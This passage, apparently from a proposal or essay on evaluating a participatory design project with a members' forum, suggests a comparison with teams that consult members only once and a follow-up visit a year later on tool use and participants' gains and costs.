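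If the organisers had the resources for ten more teams, those teams could survey the members once and then work alone. A good result from them would suggest that developers mainly need information from members, while a poor one would suggest that continued involvement matters.

The organisers should also return a year later, because partners often stop using tools after the researchers leave. They could check which solutions the forum still uses and whether members have been able to change them. They should also ask participants what skills, funding or influence over the company they gained, how much time the year took and what distress it caused them.
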